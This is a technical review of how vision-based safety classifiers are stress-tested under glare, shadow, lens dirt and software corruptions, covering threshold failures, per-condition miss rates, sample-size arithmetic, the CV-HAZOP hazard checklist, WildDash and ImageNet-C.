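# Stress-testing vision-based safety classifiers under difficult lighting, contamination and shadow

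## Safety classifiers, difficult conditions and what a stress test measures

A vision-based safety classifier is a learned model that judges camera images where a wrong judgement can hurt someone. It might check whether a turbine blade has a crack, whether a vial of medicine contains a particle, or whether a person is standing too close to a machine. Engineers train the model on example images instead of writing its rules by hand. The term here also covers object detectors and anomaly detectors if their output is used to make decisions. Object detectors draw a box around whatever they find, while anomaly detectors learn only from normal examples and flag whatever differs from them.

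Every such system has nominal conditions, which are the lighting, cleanliness and camera set-up its makers designed and trained it for. These conditions change in daily use, as when sunlight comes through a window, a lamp fails or oil mist settles on the lens. A stress condition is a named change of this kind that makes the image harder to judge without changing the right answer. For example, a cracked blade is still cracked in glare. A stress test measures the classifier's errors under stress conditions and reports them separately for each condition.

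### From the lamp to the decision

In a system that inspects aircraft engine blades, a lamp lights the blade, and the metal reflects part of that light through the air towards a camera. The lens focuses the light on a sensor, which turns it into pixel values, and a model reduces these to a single score. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) tested an anomaly detector on photographs of such blades. The detector divides each image into 256 patches, compares each patch with the most similar one in a memory built from 521 images of sound blades, and takes the mean of the five largest differences as the score. A high score means that some part of the blade resembles nothing in the memory. If the score is above a threshold, the system acts, for example by sending the blade to a human inspector.

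Problems can arise in this chain well before the model. West (2025) warns in *Effective Lighting Design Strategies for Reliable Machine Vision Applications* that ambient light, meaning any light the engineers did not add on purpose, is almost always present and changes unpredictably. His examples include a failed ceiling lamp, a forklift's flashing light and a passer-by in a white shirt. Any object between the lamp and the blade can also cast a shadow. At the blade's surface, the main problem is glare. Polished metal can reflect the lamp's light straight into the lens, and a crack under the resulting white patch may leave no trace in the pixels. Oil or dust on the blade can also affect the image. Fog, steam and airborne dust between the blade and the camera lower the contrast, and dirt on the lens scatters or blocks light. At the sensor, dim scenes come out noisy and very bright ones clip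 at the highest value it can record.

A model can learn to tolerate a darker image but cannot recover a crack that the image does not contain, so it matters where in the chain the damage happens. West makes this argument against the hope that deep learning will replace careful lighting. A factory pilot described in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) partly supports him. Glare and shadow disturbed its defect detector, and the engineers responded mostly with hardware. They added lamps, improved their positions, and put a polarising filter on the camera to suppress reflections from glass. They also added training images taken under the new lighting. The detector matched the reference inspections about 85% of the time, and most of the remaining errors were false alarms on white products, where backlit button icons looked like surface defects. The engineers accepted this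 for the pilot because an operator checked every flagged region. Some systems also include a degradation detector, which checks whether the image is good enough to rely on.

### Dirt on the lens, dirt on the part, dirt as the defect

In inspection, "contamination" can mean several things, including dirt on the optics and dirt on the inspected object. Dirt on the optics, such as a fingerprint on the lens or dust on its protective window, stays in the same place in every image. Dirt on the object moves with it. Oil on a blade can hide a crack, and a dried streak can look like one. Both kinds of dirt are stress conditions because neither changes whether the object is actually cracked.

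But contamination can also be the defect an inspection is meant to find. The *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (2026), a competition on microscope images of semiconductor wafers, includes particles and stains among its seven defect types, along with scratches and dents. A speck on the wafer should lead to a rejection, but a speck on the microscope's lens should not affect the result. A claim that a classifier is "robust to contamination" could therefore mean that it ignores dirt or that it detects dirt, which are nearly opposite requirements. A test with a dusty lens has to check both that the classifier does not report the dust as a particle on the wafer and that it still finds a real particle behind the dust.

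### Scores that keep their order and decisions that fail

Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, write the decision rule of an anomaly detector as S > θ, meaning that the detector flags an image if its score S exceeds the threshold θ. The miss rate is the share of real defects or hazards that the classifier fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound or safe cases that it flags. Raising θ tends to lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate, though either can stay the same. The two errors are rarely equally serious. A false alarm on an engine blade leads to a second inspection, while a missed crack means a damaged blade goes back into an engine. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) treats misses as the more serious error in industrial settings generally, and therefore reports recall, the share of defects found, which is one minus the miss rate.

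Researchers often prefer to report summary figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision at one threshold, where precision is the share of flagged images that are defective.

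AUROC does not depend on the decision threshold, so it can stay high even when many decisions are wrong. Suppose that sound blades score between 0.10 and 0.30, cracked blades score between 0.50 and 0.90, and the threshold is 0.40. Every decision is right and AUROC is 1. If dim light halves every score, the cracked blades score between 0.25 and 0.45 and most of them pass as sound, but AUROC is still 1 because each cracked blade still scores higher than every sound one. If glare instead adds 0.35 to every score, the system flags every sound blade, and AUROC is still 1. Zhang and Du point out that AUROC can be perfect whether the gap between the two groups of scores is wide or negligible. When the gap is narrow, a small shift in the scores is enough to make many decisions wrong.

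The halving and the added 0.35 are invented, but real systems show the same pattern. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) reports an extreme case from medicine. With one of two ways of processing CT images, all 242 slices with a lesion scored below the preset threshold of 0.5, so the miss rate was 100%. No score exceeded 0.19, yet the ranking was still useful at some settings. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found a milder version in lidar, which measures distance with laser light and uses no camera. They used a threshold to reject doubtful car detections. When they applied the same threshold to another dataset and its detector, it let through about 25% of the wrong detections, up from 8%, although AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.905. The comparison shows that a ranking can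 improve while a fixed threshold performs worse, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the sensor, the location and the trained detector all changed at once.

Even under nominal conditions, a good ranking does not guarantee good decisions. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, set thresholds from 150 images of sound parts, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. One detector with an AUROC of 0.974 found only 70.7% of the small point defects. Across three draws of the sound images, that share ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, while AUROC varied by about 0.006. *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for inspecting battery electrodes, tries to reflect practice more closely by emphasising the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the defects. This is an improvement on AUROC, but finding that threshold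 requires the test set's labels, so the metric cannot reveal when a threshold fails to carry over to new lighting.

The underlying problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Anomaly detectors are especially vulnerable because they measure how far an image is from known sound images, and that distance alone can't be used to identify the cause. Muhamath set a threshold at which 5% of photographs of sound bottles raised an alarm, then added random noise to the images of sound bottles. All of them raised an alarm. In this case the ranking also got worse, and AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.74. Deng advises considering a new threshold after any change of camera, lighting, tooling or material, which is sensible for lasting changes but not much help with brief ones, such as a reflection that lasts for twenty minutes on clear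 mornings.

### An average that hides a failure

Suppose that the blade inspection stands near a west-facing window. Of its images, 95% are nominal, and there the miss rate is 1%. The other 5% date from the time of day when low sun shines across the bench, and there the miss rate is 30%. If cracks are equally common in both groups, the overall miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 0.95% + 1.5% = 2.45%.

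A plant that allows a miss rate of up to 3% would accept this classifier, which misses 2.45% of cracked blades overall. Per 10,000 cracked blades, it misses 95 of the 9,500 that arrive in nominal light and 150 of the 500 (30%) that arrive in low sun. The low-sun images are 5% of the total but account for about 61% of the misses. The overall miss rate also depends on how often low sun occurs. If low sun makes up 20% of the images in winter, the same model has an overall miss rate of 6.8%.

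Patel and Jung state that when every image belongs to exactly one condition, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates for each condition, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the error rate stays within a limit under every condition, it also does so for any mix of conditions, provided that the images within each condition remain like those in the test. The rate under a particular condition can still exceed a limit that the average meets.

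Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, ran a camera-based detector on a large public set of driving images and counted how many of the people in them it found. It found 16,101 of 24,650 (65.3%) overall and almost the same share in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are too few to estimate the rate in fog precisely, but the overall figure shows neither the drop nor how little evidence there is about fog. Gauerhof (2024), in the pedestrian detection thesis *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, argues that the best method on a benchmark may still not be good enough, and that one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

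### How many defective parts a test needs

Reporting a separate result for each condition requires separate evidence for each. The simplest design is the zero-failure test, which the classifier passes only if it catches every defective sample. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to software that estimates the age of shop customers, and the arithmetic is the same for blades.

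Suppose that the true miss rate is 1%, just too high. The classifier then catches any one crack with probability 0.99, and n independent cracks in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the test has to be long enough that such a classifier would pass by luck at most 5% of the time. This requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1. The answer is 299 samples, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. Deng tabulates the same calculation for false alarms on sound parts, and it carries over to misses unchanged:

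| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Independent defective samples, none missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 29 in the top row is also the basis of a well-known rule for testing inspections of aerospace parts.

These are minimum numbers, and they apply to each condition. Covering nominal light, glare, dim light, shadow and a dirty lens would take 5 × 299 = 1,495 tests on defective samples. To keep the chance of any undeserved pass among the five to 5%, the plant would have to allow 1% for each, which raises the number to 459 per condition. The test also fails many good classifiers. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would miss at least one of 299 samples, and so fail, about 78% of the time. Testers usually address this by allowing a miss and testing more samples. With one miss allowed, 473 samples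 support the same claim. The tester should not choose the threshold after seeing the results, because this can make the classifier look more reliable than it is, as Ivrissimtzis and colleagues concede about their own method.

All of this assumes that the samples are independent. Cracked blades are scarce, so a tester might photograph one blade 299 times, but every photograph would then show the same crack, with the same length, depth and position. A classifier that misses one crack in ten, and always the same ones, would practically never pass a test on 299 different cracks, but it would pass nine times out of ten on 299 photographs of a single crack picked at random. The photographs may still be useful for seeing how that blade's score changes with the light, but as evidence about cracks in general they count as a single sample.

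Deng therefore recommends counting independent units, which may be specimens or production batches. Patel and Jung's rain data had 968 frames, well over the 299 needed to show a 1% limit, but the frames came from 24 recorded scenes, and consecutive frames half a second apart show the same cars from nearly the same place. Even the entire validation set had only 150 scenes, too few to show a 1% limit.

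### Where the difficult images come from

The most direct way to obtain test images is to create the condition and photograph it. The blade images in Muhamath's experiment come from AeBAD, a public dataset in which illumination, viewpoint, alignment and scale change between training and testing. The plain detector reached an AUROC of 0.678 on these images. The same method averaged 0.989 on four products in unchanged conditions, but the blades may simply be a harder task. Photographs capture all the real effects of the light, including glare, but they are slow to collect, and someone has to find the defective parts.

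It takes less work to imitate a stress condition by altering existing images in software. Each such change is called a corruption, and its severity is its strength on a stated scale. *KARMA* (2025), which deals with defects in structures, multiplies pixel values by factors from 0.5 to 2.0 to imitate dim and bright scenes. Every image can then appear at every severity, so the corruption is the only difference between two results. But halving the pixel values of a well-lit photograph does not reproduce a dim one, which has more noise, and changing the brightness cannot move a reflection across a blade the way moving a lamp does. Making more altered copies of an image also adds no new cracks to the data. *NFAD* (2026) uses both kinds of image for the same detector, with blade photographs taken under real changes of illumination and a second set with software corruptions, which at least makes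 it possible to see whether the two agree.

Images can also come from a worst-case search, in which a program varies a condition within stated limits, such as the position and darkness of a shadow, until the model fails. The search can find failures that no one would have thought to photograph. Its results cannot be used to estimate a miss rate, because the program selects images for being difficult. A single failure shows that the classifier can go wrong within those limits, but a search that finds no failures does not replace the 299 samples.

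## Building a test set from a checklist of visual hazards

Photographs, software corruptions and worst-case searches all start from someone's choice of which conditions to include, so a condition nobody thought of goes untested. The fullest attempt to make this choice systematic is by Oliver Zendel and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna, who set out to list visual hazards before running any tests. A visual hazard is a circumstance that can make an image harder for an algorithm to interpret. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, calls such circumstances triggering conditions. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) collects the team's main papers.

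### Guide words, from chemical plants to cameras

The team borrowed its method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), from the chemical industry. Engineers divide a plant into parts, list the parameters that describe each part, and apply a fixed set of guide words to every parameter. If the part is a pipe feeding a reactor and the parameter is flow, "no" could mean that a pump has stopped, "more" that a valve has stuck open, and "reverse" that the reactor's contents are running back up the pipe. A group of experts then works out whether each combination can happen and what would follow. The guide words make the experts consider cases they would otherwise skip.

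CV-HAZOP, the version for computer vision, treats seeing as a flow of information from lamp to decision, along the same path as in the blade inspection. A hazard is anything that loses or distorts information, and the experts record it at the location where this first happens. The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium (usually air), the single object, several objects interacting, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm.

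Each location has its own parameters, 52 in all. The medium's parameters are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. The team took the seven basic guide words of any HAZOP (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than) and added ten for space and time, such as "close/remote", "spatial periodic" and "faster/slower". Pairing each parameter with each of the 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. At least three authors covered each location, and the exercise took a year. Some combinations made no sense, since "close" does not apply to a camera's electronics, while others produced several hazards. The final list has 947 numbered entries.

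### Three entries, from guide word to test image

Entry 125 has the light source as its location, intensity as its parameter and "more" as its guide word. The experts interpret this as a light source that shines more strongly than expected and overexposes the objects it falls on. To turn the entry into a test for the turbine-blade inspection described earlier, an engineer could photograph cracked and sound blades with the lamp at its normal setting and then at several higher ones, until the metal around the crack clips to white. Zendel recommends increasing the intensity gradually like this because it reveals the point at which an algorithm fails.

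For contamination, one can start from the camera's optics and the parameter "transmittance", the share of light that the lens lets through. The guide word "spatial periodic" led the experts to an array of tiny lenses that repeats the scene in miniature, which few inspectors will encounter. "Spatial aperiodic", meaning any irregular effect across space, suggests the more familiar case of a lens that passes light well in some places and badly in others because it has dust or dried mud on it. The team's later list for stereo cameras includes such a lens as entry 916 and gives the image effect as a partly defocused area. On the blade bench, the tester would put a measured amount of dust on the camera's protective window and photograph a cracked blade twice, once with the crack behind the dust and once with the crack beside it, and a sound blade for comparison.

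The guide word "reverse" means the opposite of what the designers intended. The team's example is a light source that casts a shadow instead of providing light. This could happen on the blade bench if a lamp burns out and its housing blocks light from the next one. The expected effect is a dark band across the blade. The tester needs an undamaged blade with the band's edge where a crack might run, because the classifier could mistake the edge for a crack. The tester also needs a cracked blade with the crack inside the band. Entry 16 applies "no" to the position of the light source, which gives a shadow that the algorithm can't relate to any lamp, so some test images should show the shadow without the lamp.

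The checklist entries don't specify how bright, dusty or dark the images should be. The engineer still has to choose the severities and the number of blades.

### What the team found in stereo-vision datasets

A list of 947 hazards is useful only if the hazards make algorithms fail. The team checked this for stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between the images of two cameras. Six experts reviewed the list, ruled out 552 entries as irrelevant to the task, could not decide on 106 from the images alone, and kept 289. They searched three public datasets for at least one example of each remaining hazard and outlined the affected part of the image. The team then ran six algorithms and counted the pixels whose match was wrong by more than two pixels.

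The share of wrong pixels inside the outlines was 1.07 to 2.31 times the share in the images overall, depending on the algorithm and the dataset. To rule out an effect of small area size, the team also placed 100 random boxes of matching size for each outline, and these were about as difficult as whole images. Across all six algorithms together, the difference between the outlined areas and whole images was far too large to be due to chance, but for one of the newer algorithms alone it was not statistically significant.

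So the experts did mark difficult places, but the team had no comparison group working without the list, and such a group might have done just as well. The six algorithms were also hand-designed matching procedures, which may not fail in the same places as learned models. A second study partly addresses this by including a trained neural network. Images with listed hazards were again overrepresented among those with the highest error rates.

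The list can also be used to measure hazard coverage, the share of relevant hazards for which a dataset has at least one test image. Two editions of Middlebury, a dataset of indoor scenes, covered 34 and 57 of the 289 hazards. KITTI, recorded from a car, covered 76, or 26%. For the second study, the team rewrote the list for stereo vision and removed duplicates, which left 117 entries. Across five families of datasets, it found usable examples of 48 entries and no examples of 50. It set the rest aside because the affected area was too small, the reference measurements were missing or the experts disagreed. The 50 missing hazards included mud on one lens and dirt spread differently over two lenses, so good results on these datasets were weak evidence of how an algorithm would cope with a dirty camera.

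However, coverage depends heavily on the list. KITTI covered 26% of the first list but only 14 of the 117 entries (12%) on the second, even though the second count also included a newer edition of the dataset. The second list had fewer near-duplicates and stricter rules about what counted as an example. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the list and the rules for counting examples, and a manufacturer can easily reach 100% by writing a short list.

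A hazard also counts as covered if the test set includes a single image of it, but one image is too few to estimate a miss rate. With the zero-failure test, showing a miss rate below 1% under each of 117 hazards would take 117 × 299 = 34,983 independent defective samples.

One response is to generate the images. Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz describe VITRO, the institute's tool for doing so. The user supplies a model of the objects, lighting, weather and cameras in the application and selects the relevant hazards. The program then samples positions and other settings evenly, drops near-duplicates and renders the remaining scenes. Each image comes with the correct answer because the program placed the objects. In one trial, the tests showed that a household robot could locate a box in only a few orientations. This approach works well for varying position and light but helps less with defects.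 299 renderings of one modelled crack have the same weakness as 299 photographs of one blade, and the modelled crack may not look much like a real one.

### WildDash and the tests that call for a refusal

In 2018 the team published WildDash, a dataset designed around the checklist from the start. The task is to label every pixel of a road scene as road, car, person, sky and so on. The images come from dashcam videos from all over the world. Real footage doesn't contain enough examples of every hazard, so the team grouped the hazards into ten clusters. The clusters include overexposure, underexposure, particles (fog, rain and snow) and windscreen (smudges, raindrops and reflections). Each image has a severity rating of none, low or high for each cluster. The benchmark set had 141 images, whose correct labels the team keeps secret, and another 70 images were public.

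The usual score for this task is the mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the area that either covers, then averages over the classes. A network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of Central European city streets, scored 63.8% on the Cityscapes validation images and 15.4% on WildDash. A second network, trained on a more varied worldwide dataset, scored 29.8% on WildDash. Among the tagged hazards, its score fell most with overexposure, from 32.2% on images without it to 17.0% on severely overexposed ones, a relative loss of about 47%. The corresponding losses were 34% for underexposure, 12% for the windscreen cluster and 3% for particles.

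The ranking changed with WildDash 2, published in 2022, which has 5,032 images. The team tested it with a different network on a harder task that also requires telling individual cars and people apart. The network lost 30.0% of its score with particles and only 15.7% with overexposure. Because the network, task and images all changed, the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But the earlier figures were based on few images, and the team had already noticed that its particles cluster mixed heavy rain with slight snowfall. Images with and without a tag can also differ in other ways, such as country or time of day, so the losses are not purely the effect of the hazard.

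Further training on a mixture that included WildDash 2 images reduced some losses much more than others. The loss from underexposure fell from 28.4% to 11.0% and the loss from overexposure from 15.7% to 6.7%, but the loss from smudges, drops and reflections on the windscreen fell only from 28.7% to 26.3%. This is consistent with the idea that smudges, drops and reflections hide evidence that a darker image still contains, though the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

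The first version of WildDash also contained 15 negative tests, which are images a model should refuse to label. They included sensor noise, a close-up of a white wall and an aquarium. Ordinary scoring gives a model no reason to refuse, because only a guess can earn points. WildDash also gives points for marking pixels in these images as invalid. Some images are hard to classify as either difficult or hopeless, however. One negative test is an upside-down street scene, which still contains a road and a sky, so WildDash accepts either the correct label or "invalid". On such an image, the tested network confused road and sky near the top because it had partly learned where the sky usually is.

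A safety classifier that can only answer "crack" or "no crack" cannot pass a negative test, because it has no way to answer "cannot tell". Its response to a failed camera depends on its design. Given a black frame, an anomaly detector will probably raise an alarm, because the frame looks unlike any undamaged blade. A detector that looks for people near a machine will find nobody, and the machine will keep running. Dirt causes the same problem more gradually. The team classed mud on one lens of a stereo pair as a negative test, but dirt on both lenses as a border case, in which the algorithm should still produce a useful answer. Anyone who tests with a dirty lens has to decide how severe the dirt must be before the right answer changes from "cracked" to "cannot tell".

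A system that refuses bad images needs some way to recognise them. The team trained prototype networks to recognise the hazard clusters, mainly to find difficult frames in raw video. For six of the clusters, the networks cut the work of searching roughly tenfold. But they would make poor degradation detectors, because the overexposure network classed 27 of 90 severely overexposed frames as having no overexposure.

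### Newer test sets organised by physical cause

Other researchers have also begun to sort test images by what makes them difficult. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Zendel co-authored, covers ten categories of object, with images that differ from the training data in pose, shape, texture, context or weather. Zhao and colleagues tested models on recognising the objects, locating them and estimating their pose in three dimensions. Some of the five factors reduced performance far more than others, and which ones did so depended partly on the task. Existing methods for making models more robust helped only marginally and sometimes made them worse. The study also found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs of vision model, so switching between them is unlikely to solve the problem.

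In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. They consider software corruptions like those in the ImageNet-C benchmark too remote from what a robot meets, so they sort difficulties by four factors in how an image forms: the material of the objects, the viewpoint, the lighting and the geometry. They divide these into 16 types of stress, including reflections from glossy surfaces, overexposure of the whole image or part of it, and local underexposure, which includes shadows. The benchmark has about 7,200 items, which were taken from existing datasets, newly collected or made by editing ordinary images. The best of 16 models answered 58.1% correctly.

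That figure alone doesn't show how much the stress matters, because the questions may be difficult anyway. The edited images give better evidence because Wu and colleagues asked the same questions before and after the edit. The Qwen3.6 models' score fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. Molmo2's fell only from 12.2% to 11.5%, but it was so low to begin with that it had little room to fall. All the models had to answer within 64 tokens, a few dozen words at most, which may have lowered scores by leaving little room to reason about difficult images.

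Wu and colleagues also built a system that identifies the stress, has a second model edit the image to remove it, and then answers using both the original and edited images. With a small model, this raised accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0%. The method would be risky for crack inspection, because an editing model that brightens a shadow could also erase a crack or add a false one.

The 16 types in RoboStressBench include neither dirt on the lens nor fog. Its four factors describe the scene and the camera's position but leave out the medium and the optics, which are separate locations in CV-HAZOP. A test set could therefore cover all 16 types without including any images taken through a dirty window.

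### Failures that no list contains

CV-HAZOP is more complete but also has gaps. Each entry changes one parameter at a time, so the list leaves out combinations such as low sun on a dusty lens, where the glare may be much worse than either hazard alone would suggest. The 947 entries form 447,931 possible pairs, far too many to photograph. The team also tells people checking datasets to prefer images that show a single hazard, which makes failures easier to explain but excludes combinations. The dashcam images in WildDash do contain combinations, but only those the cameras happened to record.

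A further difficulty is that the experts derived their entries mostly from how images form, while a learned model may rely on cues that have little to do with image formation. The upside-down street is one example. Zendel also cites an experiment in which Torralba and Efros successfully trained a model to tell which public dataset an image came from, so each dataset must carry some signature. A crack detector could come to depend on such a signature without anyone noticing. If most of the cracked blades in its training set came from one workshop, the detector might partly have learned that workshop's background. CV-HAZOP does have a location for the algorithm, but entries there, such as incomplete models, are too general for choosing particular photographs to take.

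The team says the list is never final and plans to add what people learn from tests and from systems already in use. By 2023 the public version had 1,470 entries. Safety lists in other industries grow the same way, and this is probably the best that a checklist can offer. However, it works better for false alarms than for missed cracks. After a false alarm, the person who reinspects the blade can see that a shadow caused it and write a new entry. A missed crack doesn't prompt a second look, so the plant may only learn of it when another inspection finds the crack or the blade breaks.

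## Images degraded by software: ImageNet-C and its use in inspection

A checklist can include photographing blades under a stronger lamp or through a dusty window, but it doesn't specify how strong or how dusty. Software can degrade every image in the same way, at strengths set in advance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset that became the template for most tests of this kind. It is built from the validation images of ImageNet, ordinary photographs that a classifier has to sort into 1,000 classes such as "toucan" and "pelican".

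### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption in four groups. The right-hand column below suggests what might cause something similar at the blade bench.

| Group | Corruptions | Possible cause at the blade bench |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | A dim lamp, or bit errors in the camera's data |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A blade that is out of focus or still moving |
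| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Steam, or a lamp that is too strong |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Flat lighting, or images compressed to save space |

ImageNet-C applies each of its 15 types of corruption at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where possible, so each image has its own fog pattern, for example.

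Hendrycks and Dietterich, who created ImageNet-C, ask researchers not to train on its test corruptions. The benchmark is meant to test how a classifier copes with conditions absent from its training, and a good result after training on the same artificial fog would only show that the classifier has learned that fog. They supply four other corruptions for tuning, including "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on the lens.

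Engineers at a factory have good reason to break this rule. If oil mist settles on the lens every week, they should train on images with oil mist. The test images must then show different patches of oil from the training images, or the test will overstate the classifier's accuracy.

### Corruption error, with fog as the example

The score compares a classifier with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Let f be the classifier under test, A AlexNet, c the type of corruption and s its severity, from 1 to 5. E(f, c, s) is the share of images with corruption c at severity s that f labels wrongly. The corruption error is

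CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(A, c, s),

where Σₛ means the sum over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 types. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the harder corruptions from dominating the average.

A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being more accurate on all images. The relative version therefore subtracts the error on unaltered images, E₀, and measures only the additional errors:

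Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E₀(f)] / Σₛ [E(A, c, s) − E₀(A)].

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 types.

Take fog and ResNet-50, a network from 2015. AlexNet mislabelled 43.5% of the unaltered images and, averaged over the severities, 81.9% of the foggy ones. ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9% of the unaltered images and about 54.1% of the foggy ones, a figure worked back from its published score. Then

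CE = (5 × 54.1) / (5 × 81.9) ≈ 0.66, or 66%,

Relative CE = 5 × (54.1 − 23.9) / [5 × (81.9 − 43.5)] = 30.2 / 38.4 ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

ResNet-50 beats AlexNet on both measures here, but with JPEG compression its CE is 77% and its relative CE is 132%. This means it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on compressed images but loses more accuracy when images are compressed. Over all 15 corruption types, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet had come almost entirely from better accuracy in general.

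Those scores are dated because they come from networks trained on ImageNet alone. Developers now train many vision models on images collected from the web, where blurred, foggy and heavily compressed photographs are common. This makes the rule against training on the test corruptions hard to enforce, so a good ImageNet-C score is weaker evidence of robustness than it was in 2019. *LAION-C* (2025) is a newer benchmark for these web-scale models. ImageNet-C's lasting contribution to the inspection and driving studies of 2025 and 2026 is its method, in which researchers apply the same or similar corruptions to their own images.

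For a safety classifier, mCE is a poor summary. It counts all wrong labels alike, so it would combine missed cracks with false alarms, and it gives each of the 15 corruption types equal weight regardless of how often each occurs at the plant. The severity levels also have no physical units. Severity 3 does not correspond to a visibility in metres or an amount of dust, and it may be much harder for one type than for another. AlexNet's average error ranged from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. The miss rate and false-alarm rate for each type and severity would be more useful to a plant.

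The worst result is a safer single score than the average. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) score road-scene models by their worst result across the 15 corruptions at severity 3. They chose that level because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

### What the fifteen types leave out

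The 15 corruption types include neither cast shadows nor reflections from polished metal. Of the 15, frost is the most like lens dirt, because it lays a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals over the photograph. Spatter is more like it but belongs to the tuning set. Apart from the light JPEG compression of the saved files, each image has only one corruption, so ImageNet-C, like the checklist, does not cover the combination of low sun and a dusty lens.

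Even the conditions ImageNet-C includes can be physically wrong. Its fog is a cloud texture that does not vary with distance. In real fog, an object at distance d keeps roughly e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β describes how thick the fog is. With β = 0.03 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps about 74% of its contrast, and one 50 metres away only 22%. A later suite, 3D Common Corruptions, uses scene geometry, so its fog thickens with distance. The difference matters for a camera watching a large yard for people, but hardly at all for one viewing a blade from 30 centimetres away.

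For the blade, it matters more how the software imitates changes in light. A typical camera stores each pixel as a grey level from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and anything brighter than 255 becomes 255. Suppose that a defect has a grey level of 230 on a surface at 240, and that stray light adds 30 levels to both:

- defect: 230 + 30 = 260, stored as 255
- surface: 240 + 30 = 270, stored as 255

The defect was visible only because of the 10-level difference, which is now lost. Subtracting 30 afterwards gives 225 for both, so no later correction can restore the difference.

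The software therefore has to change the brightness before it applies the sensor's limit. If it adds the 30 levels and passes 260 and 270 to the classifier without clipping them, the defect stays visible and the test is too easy. The opposite mistake is to darken an already overexposed photograph to imitate a weaker lamp, because the darkened copy cannot show a defect that a real weaker lamp might have revealed. The best starting point is an unclipped recording from the sensor. If there isn't one, the tester can at least count the test images in which clipping has hidden the defect, since these need a different lamp or exposure.

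### Steel defects under blur, noise and changed brightness

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, applied graded corruptions to an inspection task. Their system sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect, such as scratches, patches and inclusions. A small neural network classifies the images, and a language model only writes the report. After training on 1,259 images, the network correctly classified 268 of 270 test images (99.26%).

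They then degraded the same 270 images at three intensities. At each intensity, software applied blur, a brightness change and random noise, each independently with a probability of 70%.

| Intensity | Blur radius (pixels) | Brightness multiplied by | Noise (standard deviation, share of full range) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | none | 99.26% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 6% | 87.78% |
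| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.76 to 1.24 | 12% | 38.52% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.64 to 1.36 | 18% | 33.70% |

The mild level raised the number of errors from 2 to 33, and the middle level raised it to 166. Random guessing among six classes would be correct about 17% of the time.

Because the test mixes three corruptions, it does not show which of them lowered accuracy, but noise or blur may be responsible. At any intensity, about 30% of the images receive no noise. If the network failed on every noisy image and classified all the others correctly, its accuracy would be about 30%, close to the two lowest results. The same is true of blur, which is equally frequent. Brightness is a less likely cause because the training images already varied in brightness. Testing each corruption separately would identify the cause and show whether to buy a stronger lamp or a better lens mount.

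The dataset has no images of sound steel, so the test can't measure a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. The closest equivalent to a miss is a serious defect that the network labels as a scratch, because the system treats scratches as minor and accepts the part if the network is confident enough.

A rule for uncertain cases is supposed to prevent this. The network gives each class a probability, and the system sends the image to a person if the highest probability is below 0.90 or less than 0.10 above the second highest. The second condition never makes a difference, because the probabilities add up to 1. When the highest is at least 0.90, the second highest is at most 0.10, so the gap is at least 0.80.

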